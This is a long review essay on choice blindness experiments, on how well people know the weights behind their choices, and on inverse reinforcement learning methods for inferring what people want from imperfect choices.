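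In the 2005 article, Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that people also confabulate their ordinary reasons, which would mean that truthful reporting has to be proved rather than assumed. The resemblance between reports given with and without a swap is weak support for this. In both cases, if a person describes what she likes about the face in the photograph in front of her, the reports will sound alike. But without a swap, that face is the one she chose, and the features she mentions may well be the ones that attracted her.

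### Moral and political opinions

A stranger's face is easy to forget, and people lose little by accepting one in place of another. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the method on opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some of the statements were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to it, revealing versions with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that the government should not monitor everyone's email to fight terrorism now saw her rating next to a statement that it should.

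Each participant read out and explained two reversed answers. Participants corrected 41% of the reversals on the spot, and slightly under half in all. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally against their original view at least once. Participants were more likely to correct reversals of more extreme ratings, but they still accepted 31% of the reversals when they had originally marked the very end of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at catching reversals than the rest.

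These participants had good evidence that the reversed view was theirs. Their own pen mark was next to the sentence, and the experimenter summarized their position aloud before asking them to explain it. Even those who corrected an answer hardly ever suspected a trick. They assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

A false answer sheet can also affect what people say they will do next. For *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked people during the 2010 Swedish election campaign how they meant to vote and where they stood on 12 issues that divided the left and right coalitions. While each participant filled in the form, the experimenter secretly prepared another that favoured the opposite side, with about seven answers altered, and then stuck it over the original. Participants corrected 22% of the altered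 answers they had to explain, and 92% of participants accepted a total score that placed them on the opposite side.

He then asked again how they meant to vote. On a 100-millimetre scale, their answers had moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the false score. In a control group of 47 people, who discussed their real answers, the shift was 1.7 millimetres. One participant in ten switched coalitions, and another 19% went from supporting a side to being undecided. Hall and colleagues describe 48% as willing to consider changing sides, but that figure includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after. They measured intentions within a single interview, not votes.

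The effect on voting has not appeared in every study. An Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), found no change in voting intentions. Its participants were also less confident about altered answers than about real ones, even when they did not notice the alteration. In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), participants who received false feedback on their survey answers did come to see themselves as more open to rival candidates. The paper suggests that people look at their own answers and infer what explains them. Nisbett and Wilson proposed something similar in 1977, but here the experimenter has falsified the behaviour that people are trying to explain.

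Researchers have reported similar shifts in simpler choices. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, mention findings that people like a rejected option more within seconds of being given it as if they had chosen it.

### Recalling the choice before seeing the card

People who miss a swap might still have a usable memory of what they chose. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) tested this in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* by repeating the card experiment with 30 management and engineering students. The experimenter made three swaps with each student. After two, he handed over the card and asked for reasons in the usual way. After the other, he handed over the card face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes before letting her turn it over.

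The interviewer asked the student to imagine herself back at the moment of choosing, hearing his question and seeing the two faces again. He asked what she had looked at first, what happened next, and how she knew she had decided. He never asked why, because people tend to answer that question with justifications. He also suggested nothing about the faces. If she began to generalise about how she chooses, he led her back to this choice.

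| When the swap came to light | After the interview (25 swaps) | Without the interview (48 swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| At once, on seeing the card | 8 | 5 |
| Around the time the experimenter revealed the trick, with the student clearly identifying the picture | 9 | 4 |
| Afterwards, with more prompting or less certainty | 3 | 7 |
| Never | 5 | 32 |

In total, students detected 80% of the swaps after an interview and 33% without one, even though the interview made them wait far longer before they saw the card. But these totals probably overstate the benefit. When the experimenter later asked which pictures he might have swapped, some students named the one he had asked so many questions about. Half an hour of talking about a picture makes it stand out, even to a student who didn't notice the swap. The students' immediate reactions are better evidence, and these showed that they detected 32%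 of the swaps with an interview and 10% without one.

The interviewer also knew which cards he had swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues chose not to use a blind interviewer because they wanted to follow the original procedure, in which one person did the trick and asked the questions. They checked the transcripts for hints about the faces, but a transcript can't show tone of voice or an expectant look as the student reaches for the card.

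The interviews produced long accounts of how students chose. Some said they had laid one remembered face over the other like tracing paper, and others that they had imagined meeting the woman and noticed whether they wanted to talk to her or step back. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that these accounts are reliable, because the students remembered their choices well enough to notice the swap. However, a student can remember correctly which face she chose and still be wrong about how she came to choose it. Response times offer some independent support for the accounts. Choices that students described as immediate had taken 1.2 seconds on average, while those they described as difficult had taken 4.5.

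### Noticing without objecting

All these experiments relied on participants to report swaps, and none told them to watch for errors. Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether people notice swaps but keep quiet. In their first experiment, 41 people in Tübingen chose which of two colour photographs they thought had scored higher in a competition. On 8 of 30 trials, the computer then displayed the photograph they had not chosen. Participants looked at it for five seconds while a camera measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised, and then explained their choice.

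Participants objected to 56% of the swaps. The experimenters then explained the trick and gave them a sheet with all 30 pairs. Participants marked 84% of the swapped pairs and few others. Ten people had never objected, yet they marked 6.7 of their 8 swaps on average. Nine of them said they had taken the wrong pictures to be part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for them anyway. One person was audibly surprised by the first two swaps and went on to justify both pictures. The speaker knows that reasons like these are made up, so they are not confabulations.

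The second experiment used greyscale women's faces, as in the original study, and the results were less clear. The 23 participants objected to 60% of the swaps but later marked only 43%. They marked 20 of the 68 swaps they had let pass, compared with 115 of 138 in the first experiment. Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments to estimate that people had noticed about two thirds of the swaps they did not report, but this figure depends heavily on the colour photographs. Forgetting explains part of the gap, since participants later marked only 53% of the face swaps they had objected to. If they remembered the swaps they noticed silently as well as those they objected to aloud, they had noticed roughly half of the face swaps they let pass.

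The marks on the sheet are also only indirect evidence that participants noticed the swaps. Once a participant knows about the trick, she may remember a dull photograph, decide she would never have chosen it, and mark the pair, even though she noticed nothing at the time. The pupil measurements avoid this problem. In both experiments, pupils widened more after a swap than after a trial without one, and by about the same amount whether or not the participant objected.

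Swaps that participants neither objected to nor marked later are the most important test of the claim that people always notice. In these trials, the pupil widening was statistically significant for faces but not for photographs, for which there were only 16 such trials from 11 people. An earlier pupil study also found widening on swaps that people accepted, and the researchers attributed it to mental effort without awareness of the swap. Grassi and colleagues think this is unlikely because so many of their participants described the swaps afterwards. Pupil widening alone shows that a picture was surprising or demanding, but not that the person could have said what was wrong with it.

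How often people notice a swap varies a great deal with the study's design. Participants in the second Tübingen experiment objected less when the two faces were about equally attractive, and more when they had been confident of their choice. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85% of swaps. In *This is the person you selected* (2014), a study of decisions about faces, people missed 27% to 68% of swaps at the time, missing the most after a 48-hour delay.

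The experimenter's apparent competence also affects how often people object to a swap. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) interrupted a computer version of the face task with a fake Windows error. An actor playing the experimenter fixed it, either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skills. On the next swap, 44% of those who had met the incompetent experimenter said they had chosen the other face, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one. In two further experiments, the researchers raised doubts about the experimenter's competence before the task began, through gossip in the waiting room in one and a welcome message to 442 people online in the other. Both methods increased objections to the first swap, but the effect soon faded.

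Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a feeling of error that varies in strength, and that people object only when it passes a threshold. People who trust the experimenter need a stronger feeling before they blame the experimenter rather than themselves. This would also explain why, in the later experiments, participants whose experimenter seemed incompetent objected slightly more often when there had been no swap.

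### Three explanations for silence

If people who say nothing about a swap do not know it happened, they should be unable to identify the swapped pictures later, except by guessing or working it out. Their pupils should respond as they do in a trial without a swap, and their opinion of the experimenter should not affect whether they speak up. If they know and keep quiet, they should be able to identify the swaps, look as surprised as people who object, and speak up more when it is easier to do so. Petitmengin and colleagues propose instead that people remember the face they chose but do not consult that memory, because the card in their hand gives them enough to talk about. If so, guided recall should help them detect swaps they had really not noticed.

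The Tübingen results rule out failure to notice the change as a general explanation for why people don't object, at least in computer tasks with memorable pictures. It seems less likely that most participants in the original card experiment noticed the change and kept quiet. Johansson and colleagues note that if they had stopped after asking whether anything had seemed odd, they would have recorded only one detection beyond those made during the task. When Grassi and colleagues asked whether participants had noticed anything special, before revealing the trick, 30 of the 41 in the first experiment mentioned the changed pictures, including some who had not objected earlier. Grassi and colleagues accept that their findings may not fully apply to card tricks. A person may blame the computer for a change, or think she pressed the wrong key, but the same change seems physically impossible when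 somebody hands her a card. Politeness might keep her quiet in the interview too, but it is harder to see why it would make her act surprised when she hears about the trick.

### What a missed swap says about self-knowledge

A missed swap shows that a person either lost track of what she chose or was unwilling to object. It is only indirect evidence about whether she knew why she chose it. Suppose she knowingly picks a face for its smile. The experimenter then hands her a picture of an unsmiling woman, and because she trusts him, she says she liked the eyes. That explanation is a confabulation, but she would have given the right one before the swap. Another participant might catch every swap and still be wrong about what attracted her to each face.

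People sometimes object even to an outcome they wanted. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people confidently rejected a face they wanted when they had reached it through the wrong movement. They were apparently checking the result against what they had done as well as what they liked.

People who accept an outcome they did not choose may still give reasons that fit their original preference. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, participants detected at most 37% of swaps between financial options. But 62% of the explanations from those who did not detect a swap matched their initial preference, and only 20% implied a significant change. Counting every missed swap as a confabulation would therefore overestimate how often participants confabulated.

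The method establishes that ordinary people can sincerely give false reasons, and that listeners may be unable to tell these reasons from others. It can't show how often this happens when nobody interferes, because the experimenter supplies the false belief about what the person chose. The closest parallel in data collection is a labeller who explains an earlier choice while looking at a record of it. If the record is wrong, she may explain a choice she didn't make. The same limits apply to a 2026 experiment that swapped people's choices between chatbot answers. To learn whether a smile influenced someone's choice, an experimenter would have to vary the smiles over many pairs of faces and see whether the person's choices changed with them.

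## How well people know what they gave weight to, 1970s to 2025

For decades, psychologists have compared the weights a person says they gave to different attributes with the weights fitted to many of that person's choices, mostly among job applicants, shares and rented homes. Unlike choice blindness experiments, these studies measure how wrong people are about what they gave weight to in choices they really made. The early results seemed to support the claim that people only infer their reasons. More recent results show much better self-knowledge, at least when people choose from a table that lists the attributes.

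### Fitting weights to choices

Suppose a labeller compares many pairs of replies, and somebody has scored every reply from 0 to 1 for clarity and for completeness. The simplest model of her choices multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts that she will pick the reply with the higher total. An analyst estimates from her past choices that clarity had a weight of 0.8 and completeness 0.2. She says that they counted equally. For the next pair, the two sets of weights predict opposite choices:

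| | Reply A (clarity 0.5, completeness 0.2) | Reply B (clarity 0.2, completeness 0.8) | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights (0.8, 0.2) | 0.40 + 0.04 = 0.44 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | A |
| Stated weights (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 | B |

An analyst can learn little about the weights from one choice. Reply A is 0.3 better on clarity and reply B is 0.6 better on completeness. Under this model, if she picks A, the analyst learns only that she gave clarity more than twice the weight of completeness, or more than two thirds of the total. A choice between replies with a different trade-off would narrow the range. If one reply were better on both attributes, the choice would not help, because any positive weights predict the same choice. People are also inconsistent, so analysts usually let the gap between the totals set the probability of a choice, as in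 the Bradley–Terry model. They therefore need many choices from each person.

The usual measure of self-knowledge is the correlation between the weights fitted to a person's choices and the weights the person states. Someone who exaggerates every weight by the same factor can still get a correlation of 1.

Many early studies asked people to judge single cases instead of choosing between two, and estimated the weights from those judgements by linear regression. Participants often stated their weights by dividing 100 points among the attributes. In a 1972 study reviewed by Newell and Shanks, Paul Slovic and colleagues had 13 professional stockbrokers judge shares using eight indicators, and found a correlation of only 0.34 between stated and estimated weights. Each indicator was the most important according to at least one broker. Across these studies, people tended to overstate the importance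 of minor attributes and understate that of major ones.

### Why a low correlation may not mean poor self-knowledge

People often take shortcuts when they choose, although the early analysts generally assumed that everyone adds up all the attributes with fixed weights. A labeller might choose the clearer reply and consider completeness only when two replies are equally clear. If a researcher asks her to divide 100 points between clarity and completeness, no answer describes how she chose.

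In a commentary published with Newell and Shanks's paper, Tim Rakow wrote that in such studies the analyst and the person both try to recover the same process, the analyst from the choices and the person by describing it. When the results disagree, researchers usually blame the person, although the analyst may have used the wrong model. Rakow gave an example from a study of predictions about university applicants, in which one of the "judges" was a formula that used seven pieces of information to estimate each applicant's chance of an offer. When he analysed the formula's answers with the same regression he used for the human judges, only five of the seven seemed to have a reliable influence. A person who truthfully said that she had used all seven would have appeared to lack insight.

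The choice of cases can cause a similar error. Researchers prefer attributes that vary independently because their effects are easier to separate. In real patients, however, excess weight and high blood pressure often go together, and a doctor may use either as a sign of the same risk. If a researcher invents patients who have one without the other, the doctor may still switch between them and then say that both are very important, but the regression will give each only a moderate weight. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty found higher correlations between stated and fitted weights when they kept the attributes related as they are in reality.

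### What makes a test of awareness fair

Newell and Shanks proposed four criteria for testing whether people are aware of what influenced a decision. The test should be reliable, meaning that things that did not affect the decision, such as a wish to look good, should not affect the answer. It should be relevant, with questions about the information that drove the decision. It should be immediate, taking place during the decision or as soon as possible afterwards. And it should be sensitive, meaning that the conditions should help people remember, for example by showing them the same information again.

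By these standards, many studies of weights were poor tests. People stated their weights once, sometimes after hundreds of judgements, while the fitted weights were based on all of those judgements. The question was also often ambiguous. A doctor who is asked how important cholesterol is may answer with what she knows about heart disease, when the researcher wants to know how much cholesterol affected her prescriptions.

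Better tests have generally found more self-knowledge. David Lagnado and colleagues had people learn to predict an outcome from several cues, and after each prediction asked how much they had relied on each cue. These ratings correlated strongly with cue weights fitted to their predictions. A commentary on the study objected that repeated questions could push people into a more conscious strategy. Lagnado's team had found that the questions didn't change accuracy, but people can reach the same accuracy with different strategies.

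Recognition tests don't interrupt people while they decide. Clare Harries and colleagues asked general practitioners whether they would prescribe drugs to 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 attributes. Ten months later, they showed each doctor 12 bar charts of fitted weights, including the doctor's own, and asked which three seemed closest to their own weights. Doctors included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)* (2017), an essay on this literature, points out that knowledge can be hard to put into words without being unconscious, which fits the doctors' better-than-chance results.

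In Reilly and Doherty's studies, people recognised their own weights impressively well, but the correlations between the weights they stated and those fitted to their judgements were still poor to moderate, as in earlier studies. For almost everybody, the fitted weights also predicted new judgements better than the stated ones did. Predictions based only on stated weights will therefore be less accurate, even if the person would recognise the right weights on seeing them.

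### Objections to the four criteria

Newell and Shanks concluded in their review that there was little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. Several commentators complained that the review's criteria made this conclusion too easy to reach. Jonathan Evans compared the criteria to a presumption of innocence, under which every decision counts as conscious until proven otherwise. Ran Hassin and Maxim Milyavsky imagined a species that takes the opposite view, whose scientists apply equally strict standards to evidence for conscious influences and conclude that those hardly exist. Shanks and Newell replied in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making* that beliefs people can report clearly do cause behaviour. For example, a man who is told that a light switch has been disconnected will stop pressing it. The dispute matters less for studies of weights, because a correlation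 of 0.34 or 0.80 doesn't change with which side has the burden of proof.

Ryan Ogilvie and Peter Carruthers argued that a person who can report a weight afterwards may not have been aware of it while choosing. The doctor who recognises her own bar chart may be remembering how she tends to prescribe, without ever having consciously followed that policy. Shanks and Newell accepted that it is hard to show that reported knowledge caused a decision. How people came to know their weights may not matter to a developer who only wants accurate ones, but it does matter for the claim that people observe their own thinking.

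Erik Helzer and David Dunning argued that people may know which information they used without knowing why they used it the way they did. In a well-known problem, people choose between a drug that will save 200 of 600 patients for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. Most choose the certain option. When the problem describes the same outcomes as deaths, most choose the gamble. In each version, people may correctly report what they cared about without realising that the wording made them care about it. In their own experiments, Helzer and Dunning told people which answer most of their peers favoured, and later asked what they would have decided if most peers had favoured the other answer. People underestimated how much their decisions would have changed.

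Shanks and Newell replied that people may reasonably interpret different wordings differently, and that imagined situations often affect people less than real ones. Neither explanation requires an unconscious influence. But under either one, people are still bad at predicting how their choices would change, so the weights they state may be accurate under one set of instructions but not under another.

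In their reply, Shanks and Newell also conceded that experiments described by McLaren and colleagues had produced impressive evidence for unconscious influences, though they wanted to see such results repeated with questions during the task. People in these experiments learned by trial and error to sort green squares that differed slightly in brightness or hue. Those who could say which attribute mattered responded to new squares in one pattern, while those who couldn't responded in a different pattern, similar to that of pigeons. Self-knowledge therefore probably varies with the kind of decision. Evans Cameron's (2026) review of 108 studies, in *Thinking About Thinking*, found that people are rarely completely unaware of how they make decisions and judgements. Their awareness may still be far from complete.

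### Choosing a school

*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) tested whether people know what matters to them when they choose a school. According to its review of earlier studies, correlations between different measures of the same person's weights were typically 0.40 to 0.70. Cash and Oppenheimer thought parents might do better because schooling matters so much to them.

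Participants made 14 choices, each among three imaginary high schools that differed on seven attributes, such as graduation rate, average test score and parents' ratings. They then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much value each person placed on every level of every attribute. An attribute's weight was the difference in value between its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of those differences for all seven attributes. If going from the worst graduation rate to the best added 3 points of value, and the seven differences added up to 12, graduation rate had a weight of 25%.

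The average correlation was 0.52 in a general sample of 191 people and 0.54 among 202 parents of teenagers, so parents were not noticeably better. It was 0.48 when the researchers replaced some academic attributes with others such as crime rate and emotional support. In a final study of 998 people, the average was 0.47. Some of them also saw an overall grade from an invented ratings website, which did not improve their self-knowledge. They relied on the grade more than they thought. Its average fitted weight was 12% to 17%, depending on the group, while the average stated weight was 6% to 12%.

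Even a person with perfect self-knowledge would not reach a correlation of 1 in this test, because 14 choices can't reveal her weights exactly. Cash and Oppenheimer estimated the ceiling by simulating people who always chose according to the weights that real participants had stated. The simulated correlations averaged between 0.69 and 0.79, well above the participants' own. The true ceiling is probably lower, because real people, unlike the simulated ones, sometimes hesitate or choose carelessly, which makes their fitted weights less exact.

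Stated and fitted weights predicted different schools in 16% to 21% of choices. They can agree on the rest despite being only moderately correlated, because many choices don't depend on small differences in weight. Cash and Oppenheimer conclude that parents may choose schools that do not match their priorities. That follows only if the stated weights are closer to what the parents really want. If a father says that test scores matter most but keeps choosing schools with good ratings from parents, the comparison doesn't show whether he would stand by his statement or his choices.

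### Homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, set out to correct the main faults of the older research. They recruited 300 Americans for each of three studies and kept between 235 and 251 after excluding people who, for example, had misunderstood the questions or paid little attention. After 10 practice choices, each person made 100 choices between two options with nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the other they were real films, and at the end participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. A table listed the attributes in random order, and participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing.

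The researchers did not assume that everyone added up all the attributes. They allowed for three ways of setting weights:

- The person gives each attribute its own weight.
- The person ignores some attributes and counts the rest equally.
- The person uses a single attribute.

They also allowed that people may read the table in two ways, considering either how large each difference is or only which option is better on each attribute. Combining these with the ways of weighting attributes gives six methods. In the earlier example, a labeller who counts both attributes equally gets totals of 0.7 for reply A and 1.0 for reply B, and picks B. One who looks only at clarity picks A. One who considers only which reply is better on each attribute, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, gives A 0.8 and B 0.2, and also picks A. Only 40% of participants used the method that earlier researchers had assumed everyone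 used, which gives each attribute its own weight and counts the full size of each difference.

After choosing, participants read a description of each shortcut and said how well it matched what they had done. They also stated their weights in three formats, to suit the different methods. In simulations with known weights and methods, the researchers' analysis recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of the simulated people.

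| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, using only each person's top three attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who named their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

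About half the participants in the home studies used a single attribute, so they could score a correlation of 1 just by naming it. The second row shows that the results don't depend on these participants. The results also don't depend mainly on people knowing what they had ignored, although the film result for the top three attributes, 0.42, is much lower than the figures for homes.

People knew their weights better than their methods. Guessing among the six methods would be right 17% of the time. Participants were right two to three times as often, but more than half of them got some part of the method wrong.

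### Would an observer have known as much?

People could report their weights accurately without introspection, by inferring them from their own choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues paired new participants, as observers, with the original participants from one home study and the film study. Each observer saw all 100 of the original participant's choices, clicked on the same options, and then answered the same questions about that person. The researchers paid observers more for accurate answers, but had not done so for the original participants.

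The observers' average correlations were roughly 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the choosers'. Observers were also less likely to name the right method, though this difference was smaller and less certain. The comparison is fairer than the one Nisbett and Wilson made in 1977, because these observers had the same record of behaviour as the person who chose, while the 1977 observers had only a short description.

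The choosers' additional knowledge may have come from already knowing their own tastes rather than from watching themselves choose. A woman who has always hated traffic noise could say so before seeing any homes. If her choices follow that dislike, the weight she states will be accurate even if she doesn't remember how she chose. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain everything, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in age, sex and other characteristics. Neither check measures what each person already knew about their own tastes. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested asking people for their weights before they see any cases, which would test this directly, but the participants in these studies stated theirs only afterwards.

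The researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the correlation. The scientists' average prediction, 0.44, was too low. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty were the least accurate, with an average of 0.32. The group's prediction that 36% of people would correctly name the method they used was much more accurate.

Individual participants' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. Part of this spread is measurement error, because a correlation over nine attributes is a rough measure of one person's accuracy. Morris and colleagues tested whether traits including reasoning ability, attention and self-rated insight predicted accuracy, but none did so reliably. People recruiting labellers therefore can't rely on self-ratings to find those with good self-knowledge.

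### Why the two recent studies differ

The correlations of about 0.5 for schools and 0.8 for homes don't necessarily contradict each other, because the researchers calculated them differently. Morris and colleagues tested, for each person, whether the attributes she gave more weight to were the ones she said mattered more. Cash and Oppenheimer tested, for each attribute, whether the people who gave it more weight were the ones who said they did.

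People can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, one mother's choices might show weights of 50, 30 and 20 for graduation rate, test scores and spending, while another's show 40, 35 and 25. If each mother stated the other's weights, both would have the order right, and each would score a correlation of 0.93 between her stated weights and those shown by her choices. But for every attribute, the mother who gave it more weight would state the lower weight, so the correlation across the two mothers would be −1.

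In their commentary on Newell and Shanks, Adam Hahn and Bertram Gawronski described asking people to predict their results on tests of automatic reactions to different social groups. People were good at predicting which groups they would react to more favourably, but worse at predicting how their reactions compared with other people's. Similarly, a labeller may know that she gives more weight to clarity than to completeness, but have little idea whether she gives clarity more weight than other labellers do.

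The difference in calculation may not explain the whole gap, because the home studies also had 100 choices per person instead of 14 and allowed for shortcuts. Working out how much each of these contributed would require analysing the same data both ways.

### What a table of attributes leaves out

Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were making their choices, but did not tell them they would have to report it. Few people pay this kind of attention when they choose a film at home, and nobody has shown that the 2025 results would be as good without the instruction. An instruction to attend carefully made no significant difference in MacCoun's earlier thesis, but he used a different task.

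The table probably helped more, because it named every attribute that could count, so participants did not have to notice or name any themselves. They also made repeated choices with little at stake, which may have encouraged simple methods that are easy to describe. The researchers suggest that people may be less aware of attributes when nobody lists them.

The difference between listed and unlisted influences also explains how the 1977 and 2025 findings can both be right. In 1977, shoppers failed to report the effect of a stocking's position, which would not be listed in a table of its qualities. The 2025 participants reported the effects of size and traffic, which were in the table. The 2025 researchers shuffled the order of the attributes and options so that position would not distort the weights, and did not ask whether people knew of its influence.

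Listing an attribute may change its effect on a choice. *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)* gives the example of an employer who wants to treat men and women equally but unknowingly favours men. If two CVs differ only in the applicant's sex, he notices this and has no preference. If one applicant has a PhD and the other an MBA, he prefers the man, whichever degree the man has, because he can't tell how much of his preference comes from the degree. If he chose from a table with a row for the applicant's sex, he might correct for his bias, and the weight fitted to those choices would then be smaller than the weight he gives to sex in his ordinary decisions.

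Morris and colleagues propose an experiment that would go beyond listed attributes. Subtle visual cues can alter how much weight people give to different information. If people could report how such a cue had changed their choices, but could not predict the change beforehand, this would be hard to explain except by introspection. A labeller comparing two letters to a landlord also has no list of attributes that includes the sympathetic opening line. An analyst can estimate how much weight she gave it only after somebody has thought to score the letters for sympathy.

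## Inferring what people want from imperfect choices, 2000 to 2026

Fitted weights describe what drove a person's choices, including their mistakes. An AI system that will act for someone has to separate what that person wants from the mistakes they make. Suppose a man eats a slice of cake every night. He may want the cake, or he may be making the same mistake each time. Since 2000, researchers have developed methods for inferring reward functions from behaviour, and most of these methods assume that mistakes are random.

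### From perfect choosers to noisy ones

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the behaviour was optimal, but even then, far too many reward functions can explain it. If every outcome is worth zero, for example, every policy is optimal, including the observed one. They suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible.

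Real behaviour often isn't optimal under any sensible reward function. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tracked 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers for 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They assumed that a driver might take any reasonable route, but that better routes were exponentially more likely. On trips kept out of training, their model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

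For a choice among separate options, the same idea gives the Boltzmann rule:

P(option) = exp(β × reward of that option) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks better options. At zero she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best. With two options and a β of 1, the rule is the Bradley–Terry formula, under which she picks the better reply 88% of the time when the gap in value is 2. With a β of 2, a gap of 1 gives the same 88%. Choices between two options therefore reveal only β multiplied by the gap, not either number alone.

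Economists arrived at the same formula from a different assumption. As Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they assume that a person always picks the best option, but acts partly on information the analyst can't see. If the man skips his cake one night in ten, an economist might suppose he had eaten a large dinner, while an AI researcher might call it an error, and the formula is consistent with both explanations.

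The Boltzmann approach can work very well where people are good at what they are doing. Rawat and Rust describe the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn what travellers want from a route and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. But even when the analyst knows the choice rule, behaviour identifies the reward only up to a "potential", according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). A potential is roughly a bonus that a person gets for arriving in a situation and loses on leaving it, and adding one to the reward doesn't change the person's behaviour.

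### One rule for many kinds of feedback

By 2020, researchers were inferring reward functions from people's comparisons, demonstrations, spoken instructions and shoves to the robot. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed treating all of these as choices that follow the Boltzmann rule. The analyst must specify which options the person had and what robot behaviour each option stands for. The rule then gives the probability of the person's choice under each candidate reward function, and the robot uses Bayes' rule to shift its beliefs towards the candidates that made the choice most probable.

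| Feedback | The person's options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | That behaviour |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour she could have shown | That behaviour |
| Pushing the robot's arm | Every push she could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switching the robot off | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | Stopping there, or finishing what it was doing |
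| Instruction | Everything she could have said | Any behaviour that fits the words, all equally likely |

Only the comparison shows her all the options. In the other rows the analyst has to guess what she was choosing from, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward. The off switch also requires an assumption about her beliefs, because she can prefer stopping to continuing only if she knows what the robot was about to do, and people often misjudge that.

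The instruction row covers sentences about what the robot should do, such as "Do not go over the water", but not people's reports of their own reasons. An analyst could add a row for those reports, but would need a rule for how the reasons people give depend on what they want. The Boltzmann rule seems unsuitable because it treats mistakes as random, while the confabulations in the 1977 experiments followed theories that most people shared.

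### Wanting cake, or slipping

Random error can't explain why a man eats cake every night when he would be better off without it. Under the Boltzmann rule, if the reward gap in favor of skipping the cake were 1 and his β were 1, he would eat it on 27% of nights, and the chance of his eating it thirty nights in a row would be practically zero. A system that assumes this rule will instead infer that he wants cake, and each further night will strengthen that inference.

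Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could conclude without assuming anything about a person's errors. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's biases. They suppose that the observer knows the policy perfectly, so more data can't help. They prove that for any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy.

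At least three explanations fit the cake eater:

- He wants cake, and does what gets him what he wants.
- He wants to avoid cake, and reliably does the opposite of what he wants.
- He has no wants either way, and eats cake regardless.

All three explanations predict that he will eat cake tonight and every other night. Moving the cake to a high shelf and watching him fetch a chair may not distinguish them, because the second and third can also account for his fetching the chair. An assistant that buys him more cake will serve him well if the first explanation is right and badly if the second is. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever an assistant does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

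Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation that fits doesn't rule out explanations like the second, which seems perverse. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the man's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a bare description of that behaviour. "He eats cake every night, whatever he wants" is hardly longer than that description, so it is among the simplest explanations. Simplicity also can't separate the first explanation from the second, because two minus signs, one on the reward and one in the planner, turn a program for one into a program of almost the same length for the other.

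An explanation that most people would accept is more detailed. One might be that he wants to be healthy but gives tonight's pleasure too much weight, especially when he is tired. A full version would also have to include how much weight he gives it and how tired he is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such explanations are longer than the empty ones, so a preference for simplicity would favor the empty ones.

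They present this last step as an unproven conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments, such as that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and people. The rest depends on the choice of programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation happens to be the shortest. But the argument from minus signs doesn't need the conjecture, and it is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a want from its opposite.

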